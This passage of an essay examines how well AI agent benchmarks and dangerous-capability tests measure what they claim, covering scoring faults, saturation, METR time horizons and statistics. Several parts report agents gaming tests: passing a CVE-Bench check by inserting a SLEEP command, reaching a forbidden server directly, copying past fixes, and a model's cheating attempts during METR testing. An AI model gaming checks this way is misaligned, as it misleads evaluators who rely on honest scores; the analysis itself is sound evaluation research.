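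Later psychologists treated content and criterion evidence as parts of that case. Messick's 1995 article *Validity of Psychological Assessment* also argues that validity is a property of how a score is interpreted, not of the test itself, so the same score can support one claim but not another. For example, GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is a reasonable measure of how well a model solves such problems, but a much weaker measure of logical reasoning in general.

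Messick describes two ways that an interpretation of test scores can go wrong. The test may be too narrow, leaving out important parts of what it is meant to measure. Or the scores may partly depend on something irrelevant, which can make the test too hard (a science exam written in difficult prose) or too easy (a reading test on a passage that some pupils already know). In tests of dangerous abilities, irrelevant difficulty makes an agent look safer than it is, and irrelevant easiness makes it look more dangerous. Passing a narrow test is weak evidence that an agent is dangerous, but failing one may help to rule out a danger if the agent would need the tested ability to cause the harm.

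### Two conditions for a sound agent benchmark

With agents there is more to go wrong than with exam questions, because builders have to set up tools and a computer environment and then judge an open-ended result. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, offer a list of checks called the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Open Philanthropy paid for part of the work. The checklist rests on two conditions:

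1. **Task validity:** an agent can solve the task if and only if it has the target ability.
2. **Outcome validity:** the scoring procedure reports a success if and only if the agent really succeeded.

Each "if and only if" contains two requirements, so a task can fail in four ways.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An agent without the ability can solve the task | Too high | In τ-bench, an agent can pass some tasks by doing nothing |
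| An agent with the ability cannot solve the task | Too low | In WebArena, limits on how often agents could use the test websites stopped them from finishing |
| The scoring accepts a failure | Too high | In KernelBench, incorrect programs passed because the tests varied too little |
| The scoring rejects a success | Too low | In OSWorld, websites changed after the benchmark's release and broke its scoring |

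τ-bench tests customer-service agents. In 38% of its airline tasks, the agent should refuse the customer's request, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The scoring program checks whether the booking records are correct at the end, which for these tasks means unchanged. An agent that sends every customer an empty reply therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, more than the 35% passed by an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o.

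The GPT-4o agent's 35% has some value, but readers need a breakdown to interpret it. The agent may have solved 56% of the requests it should have carried out, if its whole score came from those, or none of them, if its whole score came from turning requests down.

Running an agent with no ability is a cheap check on any benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, did something similar with R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of agents' behaviour show anything unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). If a proportion *π* of the records are unsafe, a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of *π* and a recall of 1, which gives

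F1 = 2*π* ÷ (1 + *π*)

In R-Judge, 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a model that labels every record unsafe gets an F1 score of 0.69. Five of the 21 models in the study scored lower, although all five had some ability to tell safe records from unsafe ones.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten benchmarks, including Cybench. Seven had problems with task validity and seven with outcome validity. All ten had shortcomings in how their results were reported, and eight came with no acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. The ten are among the benchmarks that developers and researchers cite most, though they are not a random sample.

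Some of the estimated errors are large. KernelBench, which tests whether agents can write fast, correct code for graphics chips, overstated correctness by about 31 percentage points. OSWorld, a test of ordinary computer use, understated one agent's success on browser tasks by 28 points. I treat the 28-point figure as an upper limit because website changes had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks (28%), and the agent would have had to solve all 13 to gain that much.

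The checklist was also used to repair CVE-Bench, which tests attacks on flaws in real web applications. In one kind of attack, the attacker can't read a database directly but can instruct it to pause if a guess about its contents is correct, and then time the reply. The scoring program looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log. An agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in its request, even if the database never carried it out. This fault inflated the measured success rate by 32.5 percentage points, so a government using the original score would have considerably overestimated agents' ability to attack websites.

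### How builders justify their benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) covered language-model benchmarks much more widely than the checklist, which looked closely at a few agent benchmarks. BetterBench (Reuel and colleagues, 2024) had already collected good practices for every stage of a benchmark's life, and the new review concentrated on construct validity. It began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189 and a screening by a language model to 522, and 29 experts chose 445 of them for detailed review. The experts recorded how each paper defined the ability it tested, chose its tasks, scored the answers and supported its claims.

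Nearly every paper had at least one weakness. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions concerned contested ideas such as harmlessness. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12% took all their tasks from easily available data. Such data can introduce hidden biases. For example, exams that forbid calculators use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a benchmark made from them will not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Only 16% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models, and just over half (53%) gave any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

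The percentages are rough. When two reviewers independently assessed the same 46 papers, their agreement was about halfway between chance and perfect. The review also excluded benchmarks that companies and institutes publish without peer review, which include many tests of dangerous abilities. So the review is better evidence about common practice in the research field than about tests such as UK AISI's simulated networks.

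### Whether tests of the same ability agree

Researchers can also look for signs of validity in the scores themselves. Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and two tests of different abilities should agree less. Psychologists call these properties convergent and discriminant validity. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked for both by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks.

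Reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. This would be expected if a general factor drives most scores, but it also means that high scores on several reasoning benchmarks are weak evidence of reasoning in particular. In a comparison of three subjects, scoring answers in the same way had twice the estimated effect on whether two benchmarks agreed as claiming to measure the same subject.

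BBQ, a test of social bias that developers often report for new models, seems to measure reasoning ability instead. A typical item states that Maria and John go to the gym together, followed by the question "Which of them is strong?" The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that models' rankings by BBQ accuracy are closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

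The study did not test agents, because all 56 of its benchmarks require only a single reply. But scores on two hacking benchmarks could also easily agree because both involve finding a hidden flag and use the same scaffold. Agreement would be better evidence that they measure hacking ability if one used a different kind of task, such as a simulated network without flags.

Evaluators also need enough models for such comparisons. Wang and colleagues at first found a trade-off between two agent-safety benchmarks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but across 18 models the correlation was +0.02. When they drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Few developers have models capable enough for the hardest dangerous-capability tests, so evaluators of those abilities will often have only about seven models to compare.

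### SWE-bench and its faulty tests

The history of SWE-bench, a software engineering benchmark from 2023, shows that careful checking can miss faults in a benchmark. Each task gives an agent a description of a problem in one of 12 open-source Python projects, along with the code from before the project's developers fixed it. The agent changes the code, and the scoring program runs tests that the agent cannot see. Some should start to pass once the problem is fixed, and others check that the agent has not broken anything else.

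In 2024 OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept the 500 that seemed sound. The result, SWE-bench Verified, became a standard test for new models. By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how the company investigated whether the models or the tasks were responsible. It picked out 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers examined each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

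- In 35.5%, the hidden tests demanded details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests called a function by the name get_annotation, which the task description never mentioned, so a correct solution that used another name failed.
- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things that the description had not asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

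The 59.4% applies only to the 138 difficult tasks. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks, so the true share may be higher.

Faults like these make agents look less able than they are. If a proportion *f* of the tasks reject every correct solution, an agent that can solve a proportion *a* of the problems will score about *a*(1 − *f*). With *f* at 16.4%, an agent that could solve 90% of the problems would score about 75%, and a perfect one would score 83.6%. If a developer had promised extra safeguards at a score of 85%, no agent could have triggered them through skill alone. The best actual score was less than three points below the 83.6% ceiling, which may explain much of the slowdown.

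A model can pass a faulty test if it has seen the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required an option that the task description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the option from the software's later history. Scores on these tasks depended more on remembering an old fix than on being able to write a new one. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the six-month rise in the best score. Earlier models may have solved some of them too, so this doesn't show that memory caused the rise.

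OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Others switched too, including the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, which announced in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it would track the benchmark on its public dashboard, partly to ground discussions of AI safety. Within eight months, the best score on the 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

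In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro were broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks, which were then checked in two ways. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and five engineers who separately reviewed each flagged task found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark less than six months after making it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

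If the broken 30% of tasks were all impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of them. Some had tests that checked too little and let incomplete work pass. The engineers chose this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agent-led review did so for 4.1%. On other tasks, the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required. Dividing the score by 70% would therefore not recover the model's true ability. Because some faults raise the score and others lower it, nobody can tell from the total whether it is too high or too low.

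Both benchmarks went wrong because their builders took tests that programmers had written to check one particular fix and used them to judge any possible fix. OpenAI now wants experienced developers to write new tasks specifically for testing models. This costs more than collecting old ones, but AI agents have made it cheaper to search the results for faults.

### An argument from a score to a claim

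If a developer cites a high benchmark score as evidence that its agent can automate machine-learning research, at least six things would have to be true for the score to support that claim.

| What must be true | How it could be false |
|---|---|
| The claim has a definite meaning | "Automate" could mean replacing a whole research staff or just saving them time |
| The tasks cover the important parts of research | All the tasks might involve improving a number that someone else has chosen |
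| Solving the tasks requires research skill | The agent might remember a published solution |
| The scoring recognises success and failure correctly | Incorrect programs might pass |
| The agent would do as well on new problems | The tasks might resemble its training unusually closely |
| An agent that does the separate tasks well can do the whole job | It might write good code but pursue useless ideas |

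An agent could score 90% on KernelBench without being good at writing code for graphics chips. KernelBench ran each program on random numbers but never varied the shape of the data or its layout in memory, which let incorrect programs pass. The agent might also have memorized solutions. The benchmark's builders could vary the shape and layout, and write new problems to test for memorization. If the agent still scored 90%, it would be fair to say that it is good at writing this kind of code.

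The argument still fails, because writing such code is a small part of research. MLE-bench, which uses machine-learning competitions, covers more of it, including preparing data and choosing a model. But each competition supplies the question and the measure of success. Researchers have to find a question worth asking, decide what would answer it, notice when an exciting result comes from a mistake, and abandon projects that aren't working. Better scoring cannot make up for leaving these tasks out. Benchmark builders leave them out largely because they are hard to score. A program can measure whether code runs faster, but experts may disagree about whether a research question was worth asking, and may need years to find out.

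The developer has two honest options. It can make a smaller claim, for example that the agent can take over most of a team's work on code for graphics chips, which could matter a good deal if that work is the team's bottleneck. Or it can give the agent whole projects and have researchers grade the results alongside human work, without telling them which is which. Even this test might not show how the agent would affect the world, since the forecasters in METR's survey treated success on month-long research projects as fairly modest evidence that AI progress would accelerate.

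A low score would be easier to interpret than a high one, because an agent that cannot write working machine-learning code, even with good tools and many attempts, is very unlikely to automate machine-learning research.

### Abilities that nobody has seen in use

A sceptic might say that none of this helps with the abilities that matter most, and that claims to have measured them are just guesses. No AI agent has ever shut down a country's power grid, for example, so evaluators have no agents known to be capable of it and cannot check whether such agents score higher than the rest.

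Psychologists developed construct validity for situations in which they had no satisfactory outcome to compare a test with. Cronbach and Meehl compare validating such a test to the history of the thermometer. People who had only their sense of hot and cold noticed that mercury expanded in things that felt hotter. They then found that mercury gave more regular results than their hands did. For example, samples of the same material melted at nearly the same reading. Physicists later worked out a theory of why mercury expands. By then, if a thermometer and someone's hand disagreed, people trusted the thermometer. Messick adds that no one form of evidence is indispensable. If researchers can't compare a test with real outcomes, they have to rely more heavily on other evidence.

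Evaluators can also give a benchmark's tasks to groups of people whose skill should differ, such as students, working security professionals and elite specialists. If the specialists do no better than the students, the tasks don't require elite skill. If the specialists do much better, that is some evidence that the tasks do require it, although AI agents may find different things difficult than people do.

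Evaluators can also test a benchmark by changing a model's ability and checking whether its score changes too. For example, they could train a copy of a model on hacking and check that its hacking score rises much more than its chemistry score. If both rise equally, the hacking benchmark is probably measuring something more general.

A third source of evidence is the record of how the agent worked. Messick thought that studying the processes behind people's answers was possibly the most illuminating evidence, and evaluators have an advantage here because they can log every command an agent gives. Repeated trial runs exposed another fault in CVE-Bench. Zhu and colleagues became suspicious when agents kept passing a task in which they had to trick a web application into contacting a forbidden server. The agents could contact the server themselves. After Zhu and colleagues closed this route,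 measured success fell by 10%.

This evidence answers part of the objection, but the thermometer was easier to check than AI benchmarks are. People could already feel the difference between hot and cold over a useful range, and they could test the instrument as often as they liked. Evaluators can make similar checks only for lesser abilities, such as writing real programs and finding real flaws, which agents already do. The further an ability lies beyond these, the more a benchmark depends on assumptions about which skills the harmful act would require. No theory of AI ability is yet good enough to justify those assumptions as physics justified the thermometer. Builders have often not started on benchmarks for less familiar dangers. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of safety benchmarks cover only known risks that their builders defined in advance.

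Nobody can fully validate a test of an unprecedented ability, but not every such test is a guess. A benchmark deserves more trust than an unchecked one if specialists outscore students on it, relevant training raises scores, and agents do the intended work in the recorded runs. Builders could publish the results of these checks next to the scores, which would take little work compared with writing the tasks.

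## How hard the tasks must be and how to score them

A benchmark can pass all of these checks and still stop being useful within a year or two, because models become able to solve nearly all of its tasks. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best systems score too high for it to distinguish between them. A high score then shows that an agent can do the hardest tasks in the set, but not how much more it could do.

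### How fast benchmarks saturate

For the hacking benchmark *Cybench*, this took less than two years. Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) built it from 40 capture-the-flag tasks used in four recent professional-level competitions, and intended it to remain relevant for years. They rated each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest human team took to solve it in the competition. These times ranged from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. Eight models got one attempt at each task, with at most 15 rounds of action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, solving 17.5% of the tasks. Without extra guidance, no model solved a task that had taken the fastest team more than 11 minutes.

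In April 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview that the model had solved each of the 35 Cybench tasks the company could run in all ten attempts. This result is not exactly comparable with the earlier score of 17.5%, because Anthropic left out five tasks, used a different scaffold and corrected grading errors that had marked some successful attempts as failures. But these differences can't explain much of the rise to 100%, and Anthropic now considers the benchmark too easy to be informative about the best models.

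AI models took 14 months to saturate Tier 4, FrontierMath's hardest tier. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of its 50 problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) describes a corrected set of 43 problems, part of an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

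Once the tests are saturated, a developer has to rely on judgement. In the same system card, Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but was less confident of this than for any earlier model. Its main reason was that staff who used the model every day did not find it close to replacing senior researchers. Anthropic admitted it was hard to show others the basis for this conclusion, because the model did so well on any task defined clearly enough to serve as a formal test.

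### What makes a task hard

Coefficient Giving demands tasks that take top experts days, partly because of this speed and partly because a large attack or research project takes weeks. An agent that can do every hour of that work separately may still lose track of the whole. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that tracks the organisation's results, therefore classifies a task as long only if people could not easily split it into independent pieces. Under this rule, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. A typical long task is debugging a complex system in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs.

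Builders can easily make a task longer without making it harder in any useful way. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task*, Bercovich (2026) draws on reviewing tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. He thinks difficulty should come from working out an approach and finding out what went wrong. Many of the drafts he sees have what he calls clerical difficulty, where an agent may fail because, for example, it wrote a dollar sign when the scoring program expected a plain number. Giving the agent more images to process doesn't make a task usefully harder either.

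Human effort is also an unreliable guide to how hard a task is for an agent. A model can cross-reference a million lines of logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but an interactive menu that people find easy can stop it. Bercovich describes GPT-5 opening files in a simple text editor and getting stuck there. He recommends running several current models on each draft task and reading the records of their failures. Tasks also have to keep getting harder. The rules for the third version of Terminal-Bench generally exclude any task that an average undergraduate could finish in under a few days.

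Nearly every agent would score zero on a suite of only week-long tasks until shortly before agents became dangerous. METR wants difficulty spread fairly evenly so that evaluators can extrapolate from gradual gains. If the tasks clustered at two levels of difficulty, scores would rise quickly, stall for a long time and then rise quickly again, and people might mistake the stall for a limit of the technology.

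Easy tasks also help catch faults in the test. METR's evaluation protocol includes a check that an agent's success rate approaches 100% as tasks get easier. An agent that fails five-minute tasks but passes five-hour ones may have a broken tool or have seen the answers to the long tasks.

Builders can make easier tasks with little extra work by taking a hard one and supplying part of the solution. But ten versions of one task have the same obstacles, so the suite also needs tasks that are difficult in different ways, as METR asks.

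### METR's time horizon

Scores on a saturated benchmark and on its harder replacement are not comparable, so neither gives a long-term trend. METR deals with this by putting tasks from several benchmarks on a single scale based on how long they take a skilled person. Its first suite ranged from 66 fragments of software work, each taking 1 to 30 seconds, to research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours, according to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*.

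METR pays professionals to attempt most of the tasks, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

Here *p* is the agent's chance of completing a task that takes people *t* minutes, and β sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon, *h*, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time, because the two logarithms cancel when *t* equals *h*.

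An agent with a horizon of 240 minutes and a β of 0.7 has an 80% horizon of about 61 minutes. When *p* is 0.8, the odds of success are 4 to 1, so β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*) must equal the natural logarithm of 4, which is 1.386. Dividing by 0.7 gives 1.98, so the 80% horizon is 240 minutes halved 1.98 times. The same calculation gives the other rows below.

| Chance of success | Length of task for a person |
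|---|---|
| 99% | 2.5 minutes |
| 80% | 61 minutes |
| 50% | 4 hours |
| 20% | 16 hours |
| 10% | 35 hours |

The 50% figure is a convention. A group that can attack many companies may accept the low success rate in the bottom row of the table, while a group that must not fail needs the high one in the top row. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

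The curve does not show whether trying again helps. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. Over six runs per task, the agent always solved about a third of the tasks, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Six runs are too few to rule out a rare success, but an attacker whose target resembled the unsolved tasks would probably gain little from a few more tries.

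### The ceiling of the suite in 2026

METR (2026) released version 1.1 of its suite in January, increasing the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729 minutes. In a February progress report, METR (2026) called even the larger suite nearly saturated.

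METR estimated the horizon of the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours, but the interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. To estimate a horizon, METR needs tasks the agent fails as well as tasks it solves. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, so little was left to set an upper limit. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. At most 31 of the 228 tasks are longer than that. METR (2026) had a further problem when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, because the model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR treated its attempts to cheat.

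The trend across models is steadier than any one estimate, but it also depends on the choice of tasks. In METR's original data, the best horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. For models since 2024 alone, the doubling time was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on version 1.1. From the old suite to version 1.1, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55%, while that of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. Extending the trend by several years will magnify differences like these.

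METR published a successor to these measurements on November 20, 2026. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' (2026) *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new suite has tasks that would take people far longer than those in the old one. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is roughly 3.6 months.

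METR also added tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Tasks like these may take longer to saturate than ones a program can grade, since developers can easily train models on tasks that are scored automatically. However, the results depend on who does the grading.

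### Which humans to compare with

A task's length in hours is hard to interpret unless the reader knows who was timed. METR's testers have about five years of relevant experience on average, and most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. But they are new to each project, so their times resemble those of a new employee or a freelancer, and are often longer than those of someone who already knew the code.

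Cybench rates each task by its first solve time, which is how long the fastest team in a competition took to solve it. A task rated at 11 minutes might take an ordinary professional much longer, so Cybench's ratings are not directly comparable to times on METR's scale.

The right comparison depends on what the evaluator wants to claim.

| Comparison group | What an agent that beats it might do | What remains uncertain |
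|---|---|---|
| Novices | Give amateurs an ability they lack | Whether amateurs could direct the agent well enough |
| Working professionals | Multiply the supply of skilled labour | Whether it can manage steps that defeat most professionals |
| World-class experts | Remove a bottleneck that only a few people can pass | Whether it can handle the rest of the project |

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's human times come from a very small and biased sample of its own peers. If these testers take twice as long as typical experts on every task, every horizon should be half as long, but the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with task length would also distort the trend. This second kind of error is harder to dismiss, because METR measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in version 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. The horizons of the newest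 models depend mostly on these 31 tasks.

Counting only successful attempts creates another bias. If only one expert in five finishes a task, and that expert takes six hours, the task counts as six hours long, although most experts could not do it in that time. An agent that solves it has therefore done something more impressive than the task's rating suggests.

RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended problems in AI research engineering, shows how much the time allowed affects a comparison between agents and people. One problem, for example, is to make code for graphics chips run as fast as possible. *RE-Bench* (Wijk, Lin and colleagues, 2024) collected 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With a total of two hours per problem, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, spread over several attempts, the experts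 scored twice as high as the best agent.

So on the same problems, agents did far better or far worse than experts depending on how much time both had. Agents produced and tested solutions quickly but gained less from extra time. Current agents are much stronger than the ones in this 2024 study, so the amount of time people need to overtake them has probably changed. Anyone who claims that an agent "outperforms experts" at research still needs to state how long both had.

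METR has since turned this crossing point into a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The agent is cheaper only below that budget. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a first trial on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. People need about 16 hours of work to speed up the training by 1%, which METR values at roughly $2,500. Six models, each with up to $10,000 to spend per run, had expenditure horizons between $0 and $3,300. The human figure is very uncertain, because METR based it on interviews with two contributors and on estimates by an AI model. But the measure has no fixed maximum score, and it includes the cost of experiments, which a time horizon leaves out.

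### Partial credit and the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues divided the Cybench tasks into subtasks, each with a question and an answer, so that agents could earn partial credit. In one task, the agent must get past a website's login. The first subtasks are to name the files that contain the account details and the flaw, and the last is to give the flag.

Scoring by subtasks changed the ranking of the models. OpenAI's o1-preview earned 46.8% of the subtask credit, the most of any model, but solved only 10% of the tasks without guidance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned 43.9% and solved 17.5%, so partial credit alone would have made o1-preview look like the more capable attacker.

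The questions can also help the agent. In the login task, GPT-4o failed to identify the file with the flaw, but the next question named the file. GPT-4o then got the flag and scored four out of five on the subtasks. Its success was partly due to that question, which helped it as an expert's hint would.

The worst danger of partial credit is that points for easy steps can hide failure at the decisive one. In the earlier six-step attack, with equal credit for each step, an agent stopped only by the bottleneck would get 83%. TheAgentCompany, a simulated software firm in which agents do office work, uses a formula that reduces this problem. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, divide each task into checkpoints worth a certain number of points and calculate

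score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × *S*

where *S* is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. An agent that passes five of six equal checkpoints now gets 42%, and no agent can reach 50% on a task without finishing it.

Averaging the scores makes them ambiguous again. An average of 42% could come from an agent that finishes 42% of its tasks and makes no progress on the rest, or from one that passes five of six checkpoints on every task and never finishes. The first agent is dangerous now, and the second's successor may very suddenly become dangerous if it learns the missing step. Builders should therefore publish the share of tasks completed next to the average score.

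It is even better to report each stage separately. ExploitBench, which tests whether agents can develop attacks from known flaws, sorts results into tiers. Anthropic reports that all the language models tested could trigger the flaws, but only models since Claude Opus 4.6 made any progress on the next stage. Escaping the software's protective sandbox is another sharp jump in difficulty. Averaging over all the stages would have made these jumps look gradual.

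If an agent gets stuck early in a task, evaluators can't see whether it could do the later steps. This happened when Mythos Preview failed to get past the office computers in UK AISI's industrial simulation. In its first call, Open Philanthropy suggested starting the agent from a point where the task is partly done and recording whether it can finish. Evaluators can use this to test a bottleneck directly and to find out which single improvement would make the whole attack possible.

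### How much a small suite can show

If an agent solves 5 of 10 tasks drawn at random from some type of work, its true success rate on that work could easily be anywhere from 24% to 76%. That range is a 95% interval by Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. A more cautious method gives 19% to 81%.

| Result | 95% interval for the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 10 | 24% to 76% |
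| 50 of 100 | 40% to 60% |
| 500 of 1,000 | 47% to 53% |

If a developer's threshold is 60%, a score of 5 out of 10 cannot show which side of it the agent is on.

Even these intervals are too narrow if the tasks resemble each other. Anthropic ran 250 trials, five from each of 50 starting points, to test whether Mythos Preview could develop attacks on an old version of the Firefox browser. Almost every successful trial relied on the same two flaws, regardless of starting point. The trials were therefore very strong evidence that the model could exploit those two flaws, but much weaker evidence about its ability to exploit others. Anthropic removed the two flaws and ran the test again, and Mythos Preview still did better than the earlier models.

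Statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of tasks by the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of tasks in each family and *r* is the correlation between results within a family. For 100 tasks in families of five with a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 3. The suite then gives about as much information as 33 independent tasks, and the margin of error grows from about 10 percentage points to 17.

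Repeating the same tasks makes a score more precise, but adding new tasks helps more. Suppose an agent always solves a third of the tasks, never solves another third and solves the rest half the time, roughly as GPT-5 did. With 30 tasks and one run of each, its score will typically miss its true average by about 9 percentage points. Running each task six times reduces this to about 8 points. Running 180 different tasks once each, which takes the same number of runs, would reduce it to less than 4.

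Mythos Preview's perfect score on Cybench came from 350 attempts at only 35 different tasks. If all the attempts were independent, they would suggest a success rate of at least 99% on similar tasks, but 35 tasks support a lower limit of only about 90%.

METR's intervals account for variation across task families, tasks and runs. METR calculates them by bootstrapping. It draws a random sample of task families from the existing ones, with repeats allowed, then samples tasks within each family and runs within each task, and fits the curve again. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. The interval doesn't cover errors in the human times, faults in the scoring, or the possibility that the whole suite is easier than the work that matters.

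An error bar should cover every source of variation that could change the claim. To estimate how often an agent can get through one particular network, UK AISI needs many runs on that network. To make a claim about company networks in general, it needs many networks, and a thousand runs on one of them would not help much.

Comparing two agents takes less data if both attempt the same tasks. Suppose one agent solves 50 of 100 tasks and another solves the same 50 and ten more. If the two were equally good, each of the ten tasks on which they differ would be equally likely to favour either agent, and the chance of all ten favouring the same agent would be about 1 in 500. The separate confidence intervals for their scores overlap, so comparing those intervals alone would not rule out luck.

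METR's protocol gives developers a rule for handling this uncertainty. If a developer needs to be 95% confident that a model is below a danger threshold, and the interval includes the threshold, it must either run all the tasks again or treat the model as above the threshold. It must also correct for stopping early, since a developer that keeps testing until it likes the result will eventually get one by chance. The developer therefore bears the burden of a weak test, which gives it a reason to pay for more tasks, because no number of reruns will remove the uncertainty that comes from having too few.

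### Whether long tasks are worth their cost

Most of the cost of a long task is paying people. At the $150 an hour that METR assumed in its expenditure study, three human attempts at a 40-hour task cost $18,000, even if all three succeed. Thirty such tasks would cost $540,000, not counting the cost of writing them. That is more than some of the grants from the first funding call. By comparison, six agent runs on UK AISI's Zero Energy network cost about $1,000, at the typical $168 per run. The cost of human attempts probably explains why METR relies on estimated times for most of its longest tasks.

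Running time also limits which tasks a benchmark can include. Bercovich built a Terminal-Bench task in which an agent had to install Windows XP inside a simulated computer. The installation alone took 30 to 60 minutes, and the task never entered the official set because it took too long to run. METR needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate a model on its suite, partly because runs crash and people have to check suspicious successes. A suite of week-long tasks will take longer, but developers may want results before they release a model.

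Shorter tasks give much more information per dollar for estimating a time horizon. A task is most informative when the agent has an even chance of solving it, and on the logistic curve the information is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the agent's chance of success. The agent with a four-hour horizon solves a one-hour task about 80% of the time and a 16-hour task about 20% of the time, so the two tasks are about equally informative. But measuring how long humans take on the 16-hour task costs 16 times as much.

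That calculation assumes the curve continues in the same way for longer tasks, which only long tasks can confirm. An agent might do well on tasks of up to a day and then fail at everything longer because it loses track of its plan. It might also do much better than the curve predicts if it has learned to correct its own mistakes. Evaluators can limit the expense by using many tasks near the agent's current horizon to follow the trend and a few very long ones to check the extrapolation. They can skip the longest tasks for agents that fail nearly every hour-long task.

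A very hard task can be worth its cost even if it is useful only once. The two Astra models saturated Zero Energy the first time it was used, which limited its value as a scale. But it still gave the UK government better evidence of danger than another hundred short puzzles would have, because few people would have expected a harmless agent to pass.

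## Finding the most an agent can do

GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, and its failure is harder to interpret than the Astra models' success. An agent that completes an attack without cheating can do it under at least one set of conditions, but one that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or more time. An ordinary test therefore gives a lower bound on an agent's ability. Someone deciding whether to release a model needs an upper bound, because customers and people who steal the model will keep trying new methods after the evaluator has stopped.

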